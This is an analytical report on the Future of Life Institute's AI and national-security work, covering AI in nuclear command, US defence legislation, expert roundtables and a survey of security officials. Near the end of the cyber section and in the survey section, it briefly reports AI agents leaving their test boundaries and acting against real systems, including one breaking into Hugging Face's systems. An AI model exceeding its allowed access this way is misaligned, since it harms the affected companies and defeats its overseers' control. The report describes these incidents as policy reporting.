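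Lin would judge each use separately. AI is less risky where mistakes do little harm, similar commercial systems exist, and people have time to review the output and a known answer to check it against. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and someone can contain a failure. By these criteria, AI is much less risky for predicting which missile parts need replacing than for recommending what to do in a crisis. This gives officials more specific guidance than the brief's advice to minimise AI "where safer alternatives are available".

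Lin also doubts that countries can agree to limit military AI, because inspectors cannot check what a computer is doing as they can count missile silos. This is a serious objection to a treaty, but it matters less to the brief's fourth recommendation, which relies mainly on the United States setting an example.

AI Frontiers argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons is misplaced and draws research money, some of it from FLI, away from more realistic dangers. According to the article, political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand their most important decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. The article argues that arms races, misperception and weapons that shorten the time for a decision are greater dangers.

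This is a good answer to the idea of a computer with the launch codes, but Chaudhry and Klein worried mainly about a person acting on a false warning. A confident president still depends on others to learn whether missiles are coming. The article's concerns about deception and speed also resemble parts of the brief.

### Agreements and US policy since 2023

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and does not specify how either side would verify compliance. It is also narrower than a promise the United States made in 2022, a year before the brief, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The inclusion of "informing" matters because a false warning begins with the information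 a president receives. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards.

A month after the Lima meeting, Congress put a related principle into the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The text, available in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It contains no specific ban or penalty and encourages careful use of AI in early-warning networks. AI Frontiers overstates the provision by listing it among laws "prohibiting" fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

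In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode says it helped develop key parts of section 1638 with the armed services committees. Encode had worked with FLI on licensing in 2023, but no available source traces section 1638, the Lima statement or any later measure to the FLI brief.

Congress has mostly dealt with Directive 3000.09 by requiring information from the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

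The 2026 act also comes closer to the brief's fifth recommendation. It requires a common framework for assessing military AI models by June 2027, as well as security standards for AI contractors. Congress left their contents largely to the Pentagon, whose leaders were pushing for speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

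The same act made it harder to reduce the risk of a nuclear launch on a false warning. Lin points out that a country without missiles in vulnerable silos would have less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. But the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the act makes permanent the requirement to deploy at least 400 land-based intercontinental missiles. That overview of the act's nuclear provisions includes none on AI.

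Chaudhry and Klein's warning that the Pentagon's leaders could change the directive has proved sound. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

AI may also have moved closer to nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI as already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks to manage it.

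Congress is now considering firmer rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in April 2023, before the brief. The draft would also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, keeping the phrase Chaudhry and Klein disliked but making it harder to abandon. The draft is more specific than the directive's general standard because it would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon and that the system record how it selected targets.

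The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The full House had passed its own version of the act by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require it to preserve human command responsibility, but these provisions are much less detailed than those in the Senate draft.

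## National security lead: grants, expert meetings and the press, 2025 to 2026

Chaudhry became FLI's AI and National Security Lead between February 2024, when he was listed as US Policy Specialist in the filing to CISA, and January 2026, when he appeared under the new title in two reports from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS, a Washington think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945, lists Chaudhry among its experts, although he works for FLI.

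The Future of Life Institute (FLI) puts grantmaking ahead of contact with the federal government in its description of the post. Chaudhry's biography on the Federation of American Scientists website doesn't mention grantmaking, though FLI is one of the federation's funders. Someone who directs grants can pay other people to study an idea, in addition to arguing for it as a policy specialist would.

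The post covers compute security, which can include more than guarding data centres. In a 2025 paper, Chaudhry uses the term for US limits on exporting advanced chips and on Chinese access to cloud computing. He suggests these limits may also help protect model weights. A thief who steals the weights of a large model still needs many chips to run it at scale.

### The meetings with FAS

From February 2025 to February 2026, FLI paid for four Washington roundtables that FAS organised. After each one, FAS published the findings with recommendations or policy options.

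| Date | Subject | People attending | Background papers by FLI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | AI in NC3 | 30 | Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director |
| 12 June 2025 | AI and biology | Over 50 | Chaudhry |
| 17 July 2025 | AI and cyberattacks | Over 50 | Chaudhry |
| 10 February 2026 | AI and nuclear risk | Over 60 | None |

FAS also published a report on military AI in December 2025 and planned to end the series with a summit in May 2026. FAS thanks FLI for "generous support" but doesn't give a sum or name the person who approved it. Chaudhry probably had some part in the grants, given his job, but FAS credits him only with the two background papers.

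### Nuclear command

The first roundtable covered the same subject as the 2023 nuclear brief. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants thought AI was fairly safe for maintenance and logistics, and for combining early-warning data with older, rule-based software. They worried much more about its use in war planning, targeting and advice to leaders, where there is little real data to learn from and little time for a person to check the result.

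They knew of no US guidance or agreed measures for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. Congress had declared two months earlier that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but that principle doesn't specify which uses are acceptable. Much of the American system was too old to run modern AI, which gave officials some time to write rules.

The most useful discussion was about decision time. Supporters of AI in NC3 hope that faster analysis will give a president longer to think. Some participants feared the opposite, because quick analysis may encourage leaders to act quickly. They also pointed out other ways to gain time. FAS therefore recommended comparing every AI proposal with alternatives such as a change in doctrine or a simpler upgrade. The 2023 brief had advised minimising AI where safer alternatives were available, and this comparison would show whether such alternatives existed.

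FAS also recommended keeping AI away from launch authority, training officers so that they keep their own skills, and opening talks with other nuclear powers, beginning with shared terms.

A year later, participants discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. Governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI, so governments cannot manage AI through secrecy and direct control. In a background paper for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace adds a technical difference. Inspectors can track enriched uranium and plutonium because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody can define an equivalent amount of computing power for a dangerous AI system, since data and training methods also matter. This is also a problem for FLI's proposal to register large training runs, which needs a threshold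 for what counts as large.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) divides nuclear work into eight functions, from weapons research to sending launch orders, because the risk of using AI varies so much between them. It offers five policy options:

1. Set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, including a bar on launch authority.
2. Design special tests for nuclear uses, covering the people and the AI working together as well as the AI alone.
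3. Begin with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, finding software flaws and helping to verify agreements.
4. Create regular channels between government, AI developers and nuclear operators.
5. Build small international agreements and norms without waiting for an AI version of the nuclear nonproliferation system.

The third option includes "firebreaks", which would stop an agency from moving a tool from one job to a more sensitive one without a new review and new tests. This would partly address Shanahan's worry that a chatbot's summary could reach nuclear planners who do not know where it came from. It would work only if analysts reported which tools they used.

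### Biology

Chaudhry's paper for the June 2025 roundtable is more careful than the brief he wrote with Klein in February 2024. He reports the RAND result that the brief left out, along with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 gave at most a "mild uplift" that was not statistically significant. He concludes that the help was marginal but that this was changing, and notes that OpenAI later rated its o3 model a "medium" risk in this area.

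He also qualifies the brief's warning that AI could help direct biological weapons at ethnic groups. The paper calls this "technically very challenging" with existing methods. It mentions licensing for high-risk biological AI tools as a proposal from experts, to be adopted only if dangerous capabilities clearly emerge.

The paper's most interesting new argument is about automated laboratories. Making a pathogen takes manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply, but robots in a "cloud lab" carry out experiments from instructions that customers send over the internet. Chaudhry argues that combining AI-written instructions with robotic labs could remove the need for manual skill, and adds that only some of these companies screen for dangerous requests. The later trial with 153 novices did not test the use of cloud labs, because its participants did the laboratory work themselves.

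According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the roundtable focused on the lack of evidence. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. FAS suggested a rapid government testing programme and long-term funding for studies of how much AI helps people with real biological tasks. It also suggested stronger screening of DNA orders, tighter limits on access to the riskiest AI tools, and clearer responsibilities for federal agencies.

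Participants favoured several layers of defence because any one may fail. The government's BioWatch sensors, which test the air in American cities for biological agents, have repeatedly raised false alarms over natural microbes, and officials have come to trust them less.

### Cyberattacks and stolen models

In July 2025 most participants thought AI had helped attackers only a little so far. Criminals were already making money from stolen passwords and deceptive emails, so they had little reason to invest in new methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports more concern about agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) and about weak security at the companies developing them.

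Chaudhry's paper, which FAS published with his name spelled "Chaudry", is about protecting model weights. Stealing a leading model costs far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train one. He draws heavily on a RAND study that identified 38 ways of attacking the weights, including bribing an employee, breaking into the company's network and tampering with equipment before delivery.

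His answer is to combine defences so that a thief has to defeat several of them:

- **Encryption.** The company encrypts the weights in storage and while moving them.
- **Confidential computing.** The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so an intruder who controls the operating system still cannot read them.
- **Limited access.** Few employees can reach the weights, and a second person must approve any transfer.
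- **Monitoring.** The company keeps tamper-proof logs and looks for unusual transfers.

Chaudhry acknowledges that confidential computing was not yet ready for the very large groups of chips that train the biggest models. He also asks how companies can guard against disloyal employees without losing the foreign researchers they depend on. The 2023 cyber brief had called for minimum security requirements, but here he leaves open whether the measures should be compulsory. The sourcing is still uneven. The footnote for the White House's 2024 memorandum on AI links to a different memorandum, on critical infrastructure.

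FAS proposed introducing security standards gradually, perhaps first as a condition of government contracts. That would give companies a financial reason to comply without a general licensing law. It also suggested making developers liable for some harms, testing models for cyber risks before release, and rehearsing responses to attacks by AI agents. Its other options included giving federal, state and local governments more technical staff, paying for defensive tools, and beginning limited international talks on the worst dangers.

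The concern about agents soon looked justified. In July and August 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that agents had crossed the boundaries of their tests and acted against real systems. These incidents show that an attack can begin without anyone intending one. They don't contradict the participants' view of criminals in 2025, because the agents were not working for criminals.

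### The survey of national security practitioners

FLI also supported a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people to more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked or were working for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported that nearly half were serving or had served in the Defense Department.

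When they ranked threats to US national security, 72% included misuse of AI by adversaries in their top three and 51% included automated disinformation. Most expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities by 2032. They also saw benefits, especially in cyber defence and intelligence analysis.

Among people who said both how likely they thought an AI-caused catastrophe was and how much risk of one they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI, 61% put the expected risk at or above the level they would accept. IST defined a catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people. The 61% includes people whose two answers were equal, so not all of them think the risk is already too high.

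Respondents disagreed widely about the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wrote in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, mistaking the median estimate for a share of respondents. At the launch, the lead author called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, which a median of 33% does not support.

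Specialists answered further questions about their own fields. Among 42 cybersecurity experts, 88% expected large gains for defenders, but 57% thought the balance would shift towards attackers in the near term, and 93% wanted mandatory regulation. Among another 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, 62% ranked wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and 62% said the same of excessive trust in machines under time pressure. Chaudhry and Klein emphasised these dangers in 2023, so other specialists share their concern, although the answers don't measure how often such errors would occur.

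Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so one person could move a result by four percentage points. IST reported that 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons development within three years. A contributor told the launch audience that 70% thought AI already did and that 33% expected it to within two to three years. Those figures total 103%, so the 33% is probably part of the 70%.

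The sample is valuable because researchers rarely reach so many experienced officials, but it does not represent the whole national security workforce. More than 93% of respondents had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. IST also stopped collecting answers six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some respondents might have given higher estimates after the disclosure.

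*IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, October 2026) describes a further meeting where people from companies, government and research examined the survey results and discussed next steps.

### Chaudhry's recommendations

Four people at IST and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the survey, and they thank Chaudhry for "invaluable support" without specifying what he did. He spoke at the launch on 2 September 2026, and *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records the three recommendations he made there.

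His first was to get AI security tools to water companies, rural power suppliers and local governments, which might otherwise fall behind large companies and federal agencies. He proposed a trusted access programme to give approved defenders powerful tools that are not open to everyone. This is a clear change from the 2023 cyber brief, which treated AI in defence mainly as a source of new weaknesses. The tools may not be enough by themselves, since participants at the FAS cyber roundtable had found that costs, regulation and too many alerts held defenders back more than the technology did.

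He also wanted American officials to discuss AI in detail with China, including its use in nuclear and other military systems. The US Treasury secretary was due to meet Chinese officials about three weeks later, before a meeting between Trump and Xi. Unofficial meetings of experts can help prepare an agreement, but only governments can commit their armed forces to one.

Finally, Chaudhry suggested looking for measures that the president and federal agencies could take under existing law, because Congress was slow. This is more practical than FLI's earlier request that CISA support licensing. But another president can easily reverse such measures, and Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months.

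### The press and government contacts

According to FLI's biography, CNN, Fox, the *Wall Street Journal*, *TIME*, POLITICO, Axios and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* have featured Chaudhry's work. FAS lists *TIME*, the *Bulletin* and *The Hill*. Neither organisation gives titles or dates, so it is unclear whether he wrote articles for these outlets, gave interviews or was briefly quoted.

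A 2026 article in *The Verge* about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which AIChief's *AI Warfare* republished in reworded form, quoted Chaudhry describing Directive 3000.09 as the "first policy on the use of autonomy in warfare". The Pentagon wanted AI contractors to permit "any lawful use" of their technology, but Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or weapons that choose and kill targets with no human involved. Maddy Batt, a legal fellow at Tech Justice Law, warned in the article that AI shortens "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and striking it, to a few seconds.

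He was more direct in IST's press release, where he called the survey a "wake up call for policymakers". He emphasised the respondents' fears and did not mention the benefits they expected.

FLI also says Chaudhry has collaborated with experts at the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, but names no project or official. FLI's 2024 filing to CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, was a response to a public request rather than a collaboration. The FAS meetings provide better evidence of contact with Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster took part in the dinner before the cyber roundtable, and Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon contributed to the 2026 nuclear meeting. Staff from two other congressional offices attended the biology meeting.

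### A funder with its own policies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists policy, public communications and grantmaking as parts of its work, and it both tries to influence AI policy and pays for expert discussion of it. A funder can affect a debate without dictating conclusions, because it helps choose the subject and because organisations that hope for another grant have a reason to avoid offending it. FLI staff wrote some of the advance reading for three of the FAS roundtables. AI Frontiers had already complained that research money, some of it from FLI, was going to the wrong nuclear dangers.

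In the survey's foreword, Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say they wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI. Before the Manhattan Project went ahead, the physicist Arthur Compton had considered the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark, FLI's president, had been urging AI companies since 2025 to calculate their own Compton constant, the probability of losing control of advanced AI. FLI's ideas therefore seem to have influenced the survey's questions, though this does not mean they determined the answers.

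FAS states that the views in its reports do not necessarily reflect those of the funders or participants. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions and that the authors alone are responsible for them. Such statements are standard, and the content of the reports is better evidence of independence. None of the four sets of FAS recommendations includes FLI's proposals for a pause in AI development or a general licensing system, and the 2026 nuclear report encourages some uses of AI that could reduce risk. But the cyber report supports developer liability and better protection of model weights, both of which FLI had wanted since 2023. Many experts with no connection to FLI also want these measures, so the agreement does not prove influence.

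Cybersecurity Dive reported a related worry among survey respondents that the government's dependence on AI companies for expertise left it open to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up shaping the rules. Grants from a nonprofit can pay for expertise outside those companies, but FLI has its own policy goals. FAS and IST could make FLI's influence easier to judge by publishing the size of the grants and explaining FLI's role in choosing the participants and questions.
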